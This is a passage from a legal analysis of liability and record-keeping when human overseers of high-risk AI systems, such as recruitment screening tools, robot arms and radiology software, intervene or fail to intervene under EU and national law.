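There is no such list for recruitment tools, so a vendor could argue that its logs need to cover only what the software does, and not overrides or whether anyone opened the CV. The better argument is that overrides are often relevant to monitoring. Thirty corrections about parental leave may be the earliest sign that the tool presents a risk, and a log that omits them does little to help the deployer discover that risk. Until a court or a standard settles the point, an employer should specify in its contract what the logs must contain.

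A useful record for one decision can be short. The one below describes the recruiter's override for the applicant who took parental leave.

| What to record | Example | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Case and software version | Applicant 212, version 4.3 | Whether other cases have the same fault |
| Output and time shown | "Reject", 10:02 | What the recruiter saw before deciding |
| Material opened | Full CV, 10:03 | Whether she looked at anything besides the output |
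| Decision and time | "Shortlist", 10:09 | Whether she departed from the output, and how long she took |
| Person and authority | Recruiter 7, no approval needed | Whether the decision was hers to take |
| Short reason | "Gap is parental leave" | Whether the override concerned a recurring problem |
| Effect | Rejection email cancelled, interview offered | Whether the rest of the process followed her decision |
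| Later changes | None | Whether a manager or the software reversed the override |

The software can fill in every field except the reason. It should also create the same record when the recruiter accepts an output, though she need not give a reason each time. If the company records only overrides, the inspector cannot calculate how often she agreed with the tool or tell whether she read the CVs before agreeing.

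The employer also needs to protect the recruiter, because the records describe her behaviour as well as the applicant's case. It could replace her name with a code and let only a few people link the two. It should also be careful about using AI to analyse the records. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for deviations in a company's recruitment decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The Commission considers this profiling, so the system does not qualify for the exemptions from the high-risk rules. An employer that buys such a tool to find out who is rubber-stamping results could therefore have a second high-risk system to oversee.

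Besides the logs, an inspector can use the provider's technical documentation, which Annex IV of the Act requires to include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. The inspector can compare that assessment with the instructions for use, and the instructions with what the recruiter does. The problem lies with the provider if it concluded that each CV needs six minutes but left this out of the instructions, and with the employer if the six minutes are in the instructions but it allows only two.

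### Where the standards stand

Harmonised standards could eventually replace some of this improvisation, because authorities presume that a system that follows a cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management.

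The most relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, the first part of the "AI trustworthiness framework", which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN opened it for comment in Germany. Treating the three subjects together makes sense, since an inspector can only judge oversight if the logs show what the overseer saw and did. In its 2023 request for standards, the Commission called for oversight measures that providers build into a system and measures that users carry out, including ones that let users understand, monitor, interpret, assess and influence its operation. It also called for logging that makes a system's operation traceable. The international standards bodies are preparing a separate document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105.

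A standard could still leave the hardest part of the job to the inspector. If it contains only items that a vendor can verify at its desk, it will have the same weakness as any other checklist. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that a standard could list the known causes of automation bias and their remedies, and that psychologists would check the list against current research. That would be more demanding than asking whether the vendor has displayed a warning, but less work than testing every arrangement.

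The presumption under Article 40 is also limited to the requirements for the system itself, including Articles 12 and 14, and does not extend to the deployer's duties under Article 26. A vendor that follows a cited standard would therefore have a good answer if the inspector asked whether its override function is adequate. The logistics company would still need evidence from its own workplace to prove that its recruiter has enough time and authority to use that function.

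## Who is liable when an overseer fails to intervene?

Suppose that in 2029 a packer at the logistics company leans in to free a jammed crate, and the vision software of an AI-controlled robot arm does not recognise him as a person. The arm moves erratically for eight seconds and then breaks his shoulder. An overseer sits beside a stop button that would halt the arm within half a second, but she does not press it. The packer's lost wages, treatment and pain come to €100,000.

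The AI Act does not settle who must compensate a person injured because an overseer failed to intervene. It sets duties for companies and fines for breaching them, but gives the injured person no right to damages. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU law has no general liability regime for AI either. The injured person therefore has to rely on product liability law and national rules about accidents and fault. According to LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?*, national courts are dividing responsibility between designers and users case by case.

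### The manufacturer

The packer's best claim is probably against the arm's manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

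The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes software customers use over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that builds a product for its own use is a manufacturer too. If the logistics company had developed the arm itself, it could face this claim in addition to its liability as an employer.

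Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive lets a court presume some of this.

Suppose the manufacturer had supplied the arm without a stop button. Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the packer shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm he suffered. Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to machinery, so he would rely on the stop requirements in machinery law. For a surgical robot, he could probably rely on Article 14, because the oversight it requires is meant to reduce risks to health and safety. No court has yet decided whether Article 14 counts as a safety requirement under Article 10.

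The court would then presume that the missing button caused the broken shoulder, if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. It might use video to show that the overseer was looking at her phone for all eight seconds and would not have pressed a button if there had been one. That would answer the claim about the missing button, but the packer could still argue that the vision software was defective.

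In the original example the button works, so he needs the argument about the software. A court must presume a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury. An arm that strikes a person after eight seconds of erratic movement may well qualify. If the cause is less obvious, he can ask the court to presume the defect because proving it would be excessively difficult. He must still show that a defect is likely, but the European Parliament and Council specify that he need not explain how the AI system works or why that makes the defect hard to prove.

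The manufacturer would have a weak defence if it argued that the arm was safe as long as the overseer did her job, because a court must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. The preamble gives the example of a machine user who loses concentration. A manufacturer should therefore expect an overseer's attention to lapse during an eight-hour shift, and an instruction in the manual to "watch the arm at all times" does not make a defective arm safe.

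The overseer's omission does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the packer, because Article 13 rules out a reduction when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. If a court considers the manufacturer 70% responsible and the employer 30%, the packer can still claim the full €100,000 from the manufacturer. Whether the manufacturer can then recover €30,000 from the employer depends on national law.

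The packer's own fault, such as climbing over a barrier, can reduce his claim. So can the fault of someone he is responsible for. If the injured person were instead a self-employed workshop owner and the overseer were her employee, the employee's inattention might reduce the owner's claim.

German law, however, largely shields employers from claims over workplace accidents, so the manufacturer could not recover the employer's €30,000 share. In ordinary negligence cases, German courts have dealt with this by reducing the worker's claim against a liable third party by the employer's share. That would leave the worker with a claim of €70,000 here, which is hard to reconcile with Article 13. The manufacturer could point out that the article preserves national rules on contribution, but those rules concern how the liable parties share the cost, and Article 13 protects the victim from having to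 bear it.

### Getting the evidence

The packer cannot see the arm's software or its logs. Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, Article 9 requires the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present technical data in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume the arm was defective.

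The preamble also applies the presumption of defectiveness to products that lack logging functions required by law. A product without the logging required by Article 12 of the AI Act may therefore be presumed defective.

The most useful records may be on the employer's servers. They could show when the overseer received a warning, how many machines she was watching and whether the robot arm had behaved this way before. Article 9 covers evidence held by the defendant, while national law governs disclosure by third parties. A packer who sues only the manufacturer may need a separate order to get his employer's logs, and should ask for it before the employer deletes them.

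### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. The manufacturer must also pay for financial losses that result from these harms, such as the packer's lost wages. It does not have to pay the logistics company for crates the arm crushed.

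Someone who loses only money cannot claim under the directive. Its preamble excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as grounds for liability in themselves. An applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejected cannot use the directive to recover lost salary, and a person whose bank refused a loan because of a faulty credit score cannot use it to recover the resulting financial loss. These are among the most common harms that high-risk systems in Annex III could cause, so product liability will not help most people much when a recruiter or loan officer fails to protect them.

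### National laws are not all ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany chose to rewrite its 1989 Product Liability Act, according to the government bill published by the Bundestag. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the Bundestag passed the law that week. The new law will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

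Austria is late in transposing Directive 2024/2853 on product liability. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that consultation on the draft had ended on 12 November, but that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. In France, the member of parliament Sacha Houlié submitted a written question to the justice minister in December 2025, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*. He asked about the timetable and whether the government would combine the change with a general reform of civil liability, which France has discussed since 2017. Until France changes its Civil Code, the existing no-fault rules in Articles 1245 to 1245-17 apply (Kowalski 2026, in a report for the Paris Bar).

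An injured worker would still have a claim if there were a delay, because a robot arm is already a product under the old rules. But the worker would lack the new disclosure rights and presumptions, except where a court could reach the same result by interpreting existing law. Those rights and presumptions matter most when the fault lies in software that the worker cannot examine.

### The employer

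The packer's claim against his employer is more limited, because many countries replace ordinary liability for workplace accidents with insurance. In Germany, the statutory accident insurer pays for his treatment and, if the injury is serious enough, pays him a pension, regardless of who was at fault. In return, he generally cannot sue the employer unless it caused the accident intentionally. The employer therefore does not have to compensate him for pain, but he can still seek that compensation from the manufacturer.

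France has a similar system, but a worker can obtain additional compensation if the employer committed an "inexcusable fault", meaning that it knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the necessary protective measures. If the overseer had reported two near misses and the manager had kept the arm running to meet a delivery deadline, her reports would be strong evidence that the company knew. If the packer himself or a workers' representative had reported the risk, French labour law would treat the fault as established without further proof.

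Ordinary liability rules matter more if the arm injures a visiting customer. In France, the visitor could rely on the rule that whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing is liable for the harm it causes. The company would have to pay even if it had trained its overseer well and given her enough time. German law has no such general rule for machines, so the visitor would have to argue that the company was negligent or that it is liable for the overseer's mistake. The company can avoid liability for her mistake by proving that it chose and supervised her carefully. Evidence that it made her watch six arms at once would make that difficult to prove.

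The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to the robot arm, whose use falls mainly under workplace safety law. If a surgical robot injured a patient, Article 26 would apply. The patient might show that the hospital breached it by appointing an untrained overseer, or by continuing to use the robot when it had a duty to suspend its use.

In France, breaching a statutory duty is normally a fault in civil law, so the patient would mainly have to prove that the breach caused the injury. A German court could use Article 26 as a guide to what a careful hospital would have done, which would support an ordinary negligence claim for bodily injury. It could also treat Article 26 as a "protective law", a statute meant to protect individuals and not only the public. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person who culpably breaches such a law must compensate those it protects.

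The second route matters most for people who suffer only financial loss, because ordinary negligence claims in Germany do not usually cover it. If Article 26 is a protective law, a person refused a loan could sue a bank that ignored clear signs of a faulty scoring system. A parallel case supports treating Article 26 as a protective law. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice held that EU approval rules for cars also protect individual buyers, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then accepted claims by buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions devices.

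The argument against letting individuals claim damages for a breach of the AI Act is that the Act expressly gives them some rights, such as the right to an explanation, but does not mention damages. The answer may also differ between the duties in Article 26, because the duty to suspend a risky system is closely connected to the people in danger, whereas the duty to keep logs mainly helps authorities and the companies themselves.

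Even so, the outcome of a case can depend on the logs. Fassi (2026) argues in *IA à haut risque* that the deployer's obligations are essentially obligations to produce proof, and that companies must prepare for them before they apply. A hospital that can show who was watching the robot, with what training and workload, has a much better defence than one that can show only its oversight policy.

Proving that an intervention would have helped is fairly easy for the robot arm, since eight seconds is much longer than half a second. It is harder for a screening tool, because if a recruiter fails to correct a wrong rejection, nobody knows whether the applicant would have got the job.

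French courts can compensate the loss of a real chance. If an applicant had a 30% chance of a job worth €20,000 to her, the court could award €6,000. German courts generally ask whether the breach caused the loss itself, so the same applicant would usually recover nothing for lost salary under ordinary liability rules.

Job applicants can also bring claims under data protection and equality law. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or non-financial harm caused by a breach of the regulation, such as an unlawful automated decision. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that claimants must prove actual damage, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *juris* (2024), it held that a company cannot escape liability merely by blaming a person acting under its authority. An employer that broke the GDPR therefore could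 not defend itself just by saying that the recruiter should have caught the error.

Equality law is stricter. In *Dekker* (1990), about a pregnant applicant, the Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on proof of fault. If the tool's treatment of parental leave amounts to unlawful discrimination, the employer's liability does not depend on whether the recruiter was careless, was tired or trusted a plausible score.

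### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have changed

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the *Directive sur la responsabilité en matière d'IA* (2022) to help people prove fault-based claims involving AI. Article 4 dealt directly with failures to intervene and covered "users" of high-risk systems, whom the AI Act now calls deployers.

Suppose the robot arm had injured a visitor after the company had ignored several near misses, and that the deployer's duty to suspend applied to it. The visitor would have had to prove three things:

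- the company failed to monitor the system according to the instructions, or to suspend or interrupt its use when it should have done so
- this failure probably influenced what the system did
- what the system did caused the injury

The court would then have presumed that the company's failure caused the system's behaviour, unless the company proved otherwise. Under the proposal, a provider could also have been at fault for designing a system in a way that prevented effective human oversight. Courts could also have ordered both providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, which would have helped claimants get records held by the deployer.

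The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Touati and colleagues date the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

The proposal would have changed less than its name suggests. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, though this would have been easier, and the German bar on suing an employer for a workplace accident would have remained. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. A recital also excluded cases in which a system only gave advice and a person made the decision, on the theory that such harm is easy to trace to a human. That exclusion would have covered harm caused by a recruiter who follows a wrong recommendation, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that the causes of her decision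 may be hard to trace.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems. A single operator would have to compensate the victim without proof of fault and could then seek contributions from other companies. In 2020, Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators, with compensation limited to €2 million for death or injury.

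Strict liability would suit failures of oversight because the victim would not have to prove that the overseer should have acted, and the company could not defeat the claim by blaming the overseer. But it would also make a careful company pay for errors it could not have prevented, which could discourage small firms from using AI. Insurance could spread this cost if insurers were willing to offer it, but Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

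Neither Bertolini's study nor the earlier resolution has led to a new bill. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, wrote in September 2026 that the withdrawn directive had no successor. He argues that until the high-risk rules apply, contracts will have to settle whether human oversight is real. For example, a manufacturer could promise to pay the logistics company €500,000 if the stop function fails.

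The value of such a promise depends on how much of it a court will enforce. Bauer explains that Austrian judges can reduce contractual penalties, but German law does not allow this for penalties that merchants promise in the course of business. In any case, these contracts only divide costs between companies. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

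### The overseer

The overseer had the last chance to prevent the accident, but German and French civil law both protect her from most of its cost:

| Who seeks money from her | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| The injured packer | Only if she acted intentionally | Only if she acted intentionally |
| An injured visitor | Possible if she was negligent | Generally not, if she acted within the limits of her job |
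| Her employer | Nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, usually everything for gross negligence | Only if she intended to harm the employer |
| The accident insurer, after paying the packer | If she acted intentionally or with gross negligence | Only if she acted intentionally |

Germany's labour courts developed the graded rule because employers organise the work and profit from it, while a small mistake can cause a loss far beyond an employee's wages. The rule limits how much of the loss the employee finally bears, but a visitor can still sue her. If she has to pay a visitor €100,000 after slight negligence, she can demand the full amount from her employer, but she may not recover it if the employer is insolvent.

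French courts go further and block the visitor's claim against the employee. The Court of Cassation established this protection in *Costedoat* (2000), a case about a helicopter pilot whose herbicide had drifted onto a neighbour's land. The protection does not cover employees convicted of an intentional offence, and the court later withheld it from an employee with delegated powers who had committed a serious criminal fault.

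Whether an overseer's negligence is slight or gross depends on the circumstances. Hesitating for eight seconds after a confusing alarm might be slight negligence, especially if the system had raised 50 false alarms that day. Watching a film during the shift would probably be gross negligence. Freezing in an emergency falls between the two, and a court would have to consider how the employer had prepared the overseer.

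Insurance and indemnities do not protect the overseer from a criminal conviction. In Germany, negligently causing bodily injury is an offence, and a person with a legal duty to prevent the harm can commit it by failing to act. Someone who has accepted the job of stopping a dangerous machine probably has that duty. The prosecution would also have to prove that pressing the stop button would almost certainly have prevented the injury, and that she was personally capable of recognising the danger and reacting in time. The first point is easy to prove given the working stop button and the eight-second interval, but the second is harder if she was watching six screens.

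French criminal law gives the overseer more protection here. A person who only indirectly causes an injury, for example by failing to prevent it, is guilty only if she deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk she could not have been unaware of. A moment's inattention would usually not be enough. Her company has less protection, because a French court can convict it for ordinary negligence by its managers. German law has no criminal liability for companies, but authorities can impose administrative fines on them.

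### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it rather than the operator.

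In a 2019 article, Elish applies the idea to accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. But a light in the control room had led the operators to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light only showed that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators had formal control of the reactor but lacked the information to use it.

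The closest parallel to the robot arm is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone for much of the time before the crash.

US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against the complacency that automation tends to produce. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

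Vasquez had some control, since she could probably have avoided the collision by watching the road. But Uber had designed a job that required hours of attention to a system that seldom needed correction, and only she was convicted. A person can be partly at fault and still be blamed more than her share of control justifies.

The AI Act makes some of this less likely, because it places the duties on human oversight, and the fines for breaching them, on the provider and the deployer rather than their employees. If the packer's accident had involved a surgical robot, investigators would therefore have legal reasons to examine the design, the instructions and the rota before they turned to the overseer.

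Other parts of the Act could have the opposite effect. The employer must assign oversight to particular people, which makes it easy to identify someone to blame. The Act also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, so a company could produce a signed training record and argue that the overseer knew about the bias and was careless to give in to it. This would misuse the provision, because knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier note that Parliament warned during the debates on AI that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, but the recitals to the final Act do not repeat this warning.

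Civil law in Germany and France spares the overseer most of the financial burden, so her greater risks are criminal proceedings, dismissal and damage to her reputation. How she fares depends largely on which records survive. A log that contains only "alarm shown, 14:02:10" and "no response" makes her look solely responsible. If it also shows that she was supervising six arms and had dealt with 50 false alarms since the morning, a court can judge how much control she had. Her employer holds this information, but under Article 15 of the GDPR she can generally request the parts that are her personal data. She should do so quickly, because the logs may be deleted after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act.

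## Who is liable when an overseer intervenes and harm follows?

An overseer can also cause harm by intervening. Suppose AI software marks a spot on a patient's lung scan as a suspected tumour. The hospital radiologist takes it for an old scar, changes the result to "no tumour" and sends the patient home. Eight months later, doctors find advanced cancer in the same place.

Who has to compensate such a patient depends partly on whether the output was right and whether the radiologist followed it:

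| AI output | Radiologist | Likely harm | Whom the patient could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | None from the reading | Normally nobody |
| Right | Overrides it | A missed tumour, or needless tests and treatment | The hospital and, in some countries, the radiologist |
| Wrong | Follows it | A missed tumour, or needless tests and treatment | The manufacturer, and also the hospital or radiologist if a careful specialist would have noticed the error |
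| Wrong | Overrides it | Usually none, perhaps a short delay | Normally nobody |

The patient in the example is unlikely to win a claim against the manufacturer, because the software found his tumour. *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion by the national bioethics councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy, points out that a doctor who wrongly departs from a highly accurate certified system therefore cannot shift the compensation to its manufacturer. The manufacturer might still share liability if its software raised so many false alarms that radiologists would predictably start to dismiss them.

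*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) contains an earlier version of this table for US law. It has eight outcomes because it also separates advice to give standard care from advice to depart from it. In their analysis, a doctor mainly risks liability when she departs from standard care and the patient suffers harm, whatever the AI advised. According to MedTech Dive, they warned that doctors might therefore use AI only to confirm decisions they had already made.

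EU product liability law now covers AI software, and claimants need not prove fault. In Europe, patients often claim against the hospital instead of the doctor, and in Italy the hospital can recover the money from an employed doctor only if the doctor acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Some countries offer other routes to compensation. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Šustek and Šolc, 2025) examines a Czech rule of strict liability for defective things alongside claims for substandard care. In Germany a professional judge, usually advised by a court-appointed medical expert, decides whether the doctor was negligent, while in the United States a jury often does.

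### Is an override evidence of fault?

A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent specialist would have done in the same situation. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a 2026 review, German medicine has not yet developed such a standard for using AI. Courts will probably start from how they treat clinical guidelines.

*From Guidelines to Algorithms* (Caterini, Guzzo and Rocca, 2026) compares how courts in four countries treat medical guidelines. German courts do not equate guidelines with the standard of care, but an unjustified departure from a high-quality guideline can be strong evidence of fault. French courts treat official recommendations as authoritative but not strictly binding. Spanish courts decide case by case, and doctors must depart from a guideline if the patient's circumstances require it. Italian courts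 also expect doctors to adapt guidelines to the patient.

An AI output arguably deserves less weight than a good guideline, which gives reasons that a doctor can test against her patient. The output may be only a mark on a scan and a probability, derived from correlations that nobody can explain to her.

Certification makes little difference here, because it concerns the system rather than the individual scan. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas et al., 2026) argues that a clinician may meet the standard of care by overriding a compliant tool whose output does not fit the patient. Article 14 supports this view, since it would be odd to require manufacturers to provide an override power and then treat every mistaken use of it as negligence. But an override can still be careless. A court would ask whether the radiologist compared the spot with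 earlier scans, or dismissed it after two seconds because she was behind schedule.

Following the system's output does not automatically excuse a doctor either. Katzenmeier explains in *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* that under German law, a doctor who uses AI is liable for her own breaches of duty but not for the system's mistakes as such. She is not negligent if she could not have recognised the error, but she probably is if the software marked a tumour in the wrong lung and she copied the result into her report. Italy's 2025 AI law reserves the final decision for the health professional, which makes it harder for her to argue that she only followed the system's recommendation.

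### When the system outperforms the specialist

Better systems will make overrides harder to justify. Katzenmeier notes that a doctor may already need a reason for not using an available AI system if it is safer than human action. Caterini and colleagues also discuss Germany, where the state approves certain digital health applications for reimbursement. They suggest that if doctors come to use one widely for a disease, a court might treat ignoring its indications without a clinical reason as a departure from the standard of care.

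A system that beats specialists on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians using the AI were more accurate than clinicians alone or the AI alone. A rule that treated every departure from the AI as negligence would discourage the corrections that made them more accurate.

The standard is therefore more likely to change in what a doctor must do when she disagrees with the tool. A radiologist who overrides a mediocre tool may need only her own reading of the scan. But if the tool has a much better record than she does on this kind of scan, a careful specialist would look again or ask a colleague before sending the patient home. This assumes the record is sound, and the three bioethics councils warn that developers do not always validate their systems adequately.

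### How people assign blame

Too few court decisions exist to show how judges will treat overrides. The first claims naming AI as a possible factor have reached the body that handles negligence claims against England's health service, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with invented cases.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults as mock jurors and analysed 1,356 of their answers. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high, and her doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

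Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
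| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of disagreeing with the AI most clearly. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the high dose. In the later US sample, both differences were only 0.42. Participants still blamed doctors more for acting against the AI's advice, but the size of the effect evidently varies, and differences in recruitment may explain part of the change.

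The German physicians' ratings matter most for European law because German courts rely on medical experts. When the doctor gave the high dose, the physicians rated him 0.76 points lower if the AI had advised against it. When he gave the standard dose, the difference was only 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. A doctor who overrides an AI to follow ordinary practice may therefore be fairly safe from liability, while one who overrides it to do something unusual needs a good explanation.

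These physicians worked at four university hospitals and did not necessarily have experience as court experts. They also judged a single short scenario about drug doses, without hearing from a lawyer or another expert.

In an experiment closer to the radiologist's case, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 participants an invented malpractice case about a missed diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warned that this could leave the radiologist worse off than having no AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that blame fell when participants learned the AI's error rates.

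Hindsight may be part of the explanation. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes an earlier warning that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. An AI mark identifies the exact spot, and the record shows that the radiologist saw the mark.

The same team then tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When she had read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 52.9% did, although she made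 the same error.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output may protect overseers from blame as well as from automation bias. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether this approach would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Tobia's and Bernstein's experiments used American lay participants, while a German judge would normally ask an expert whether the radiologist's reading was defensible. Experts are also prone to hindsight bias. A court could reduce this bias by having the expert read the scan among several others, without knowing which patient sued or what the AI had marked.

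### A needless stop

The overseer of the logistics company's robot arm sees a shape on her screen that might be a person and presses the stop button. The shape turns out to be a tarpaulin, and the two-hour halt in production costs the company €10,000.

Whether she was careless depends on what she could know when she pressed the button. If the shape had a one-in-five chance of being a person, and an injury would have caused €100,000 of harm, stopping avoided an expected loss of €20,000. The stop was sensible even though four out of five such stops would be needless. Courts need not calculate this precisely, and they generally give bodily safety more weight than money.

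The company will usually bear the loss. German and French employment law make it hard to recover the money from the overseer, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover lost production. The company may have a contractual claim against the manufacturer, for example if the manufacturer promised in the manual that a restart would take at most ten minutes and it took two hours. If a customer's delivery arrives late and the company had not guaranteed the date, it normally owes damages under German law only if it or its staff were at fault, so a reasonable safety stop would be a good defence.

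In a public service, the people harmed by a stop are often those the overseer meant to protect. Suppose the overseer at the benefits office halts the AI service over a suspected fault, and engineers find after ten days that there was none. Thousands of people receive their money late, and some pay overdraft charges.

In Germany, the state compensates people for losses caused by an official's negligent breach of a duty owed to them, and can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The claimants would have trouble proving that the stop itself was negligent, because the office can hardly be at fault for suspending the system if the AI Act required it to. They would do better to argue that the office had no workable plan for processing applications by hand.

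### An override that discriminates

Suppose the screening tool marks a 58-year-old applicant "suitable" and the recruiter changes this to "reject" because she wants someone younger. The applicant has a claim against the employer but not the vendor, because the software worked properly. The employer cannot defend itself by showing that its tool was fair.

Under EU equality law, once he establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. An unexplained override of a favourable result could be one of those facts, especially if the logs show that the recruiter did the same to other older applicants.

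A claimant may have difficulty getting the logs. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that the equality directives give a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may take into account the employer's refusal to give any information. Article 86 of the AI Act may not help. It gives a right to an explanation of decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, and an employer could argue that a decision overriding the output was not taken on that basis. The better answer is that the output still formed part of the decision process, but no court has considered the question.

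An override can be unlawful even when it is well intentioned. A recruiter who corrects the tool's misreading of one woman's parental leave only gives the employer the right facts. But if the recruiter moved every woman up fifty places to compensate for the tool's bias, better-qualified men could complain. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that preferred sufficiently qualified women over better-qualified men. An employer that finds a systematic bias should have the tool corrected instead.

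### Does liability strengthen automation bias?

Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 55% chance that the AI's mark on a scan is a false alarm. If both mistakes would be equally harmful, she should override the AI. But suppose a court would hold her liable in 75% of cases in which she wrongly overrode it and 50% of those in which she wrongly followed it. Her risk of liability is then about 34% if she overrides it (45% × 75%) and 27.5% if she follows it (55% × 50%), so following it is legally safer even though she believes it is probably wrong.

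With these invented figures, overriding is safer only when she is more than 60% sure the AI is wrong. If the manufacturer also paid half the compensation whenever she followed a wrong output, the threshold would rise to 75%. Strict liability for manufacturers helps patients, but it can add to the pressure on doctors to agree with the software.

A radiologist who sees a suspicious spot that the AI did not flag can order another scan at little legal risk. She takes a greater legal risk if she dismisses an alarm from the AI. Liability is therefore likely to make radiologists accept too many alarms, which harms healthy patients who undergo needless biopsies.

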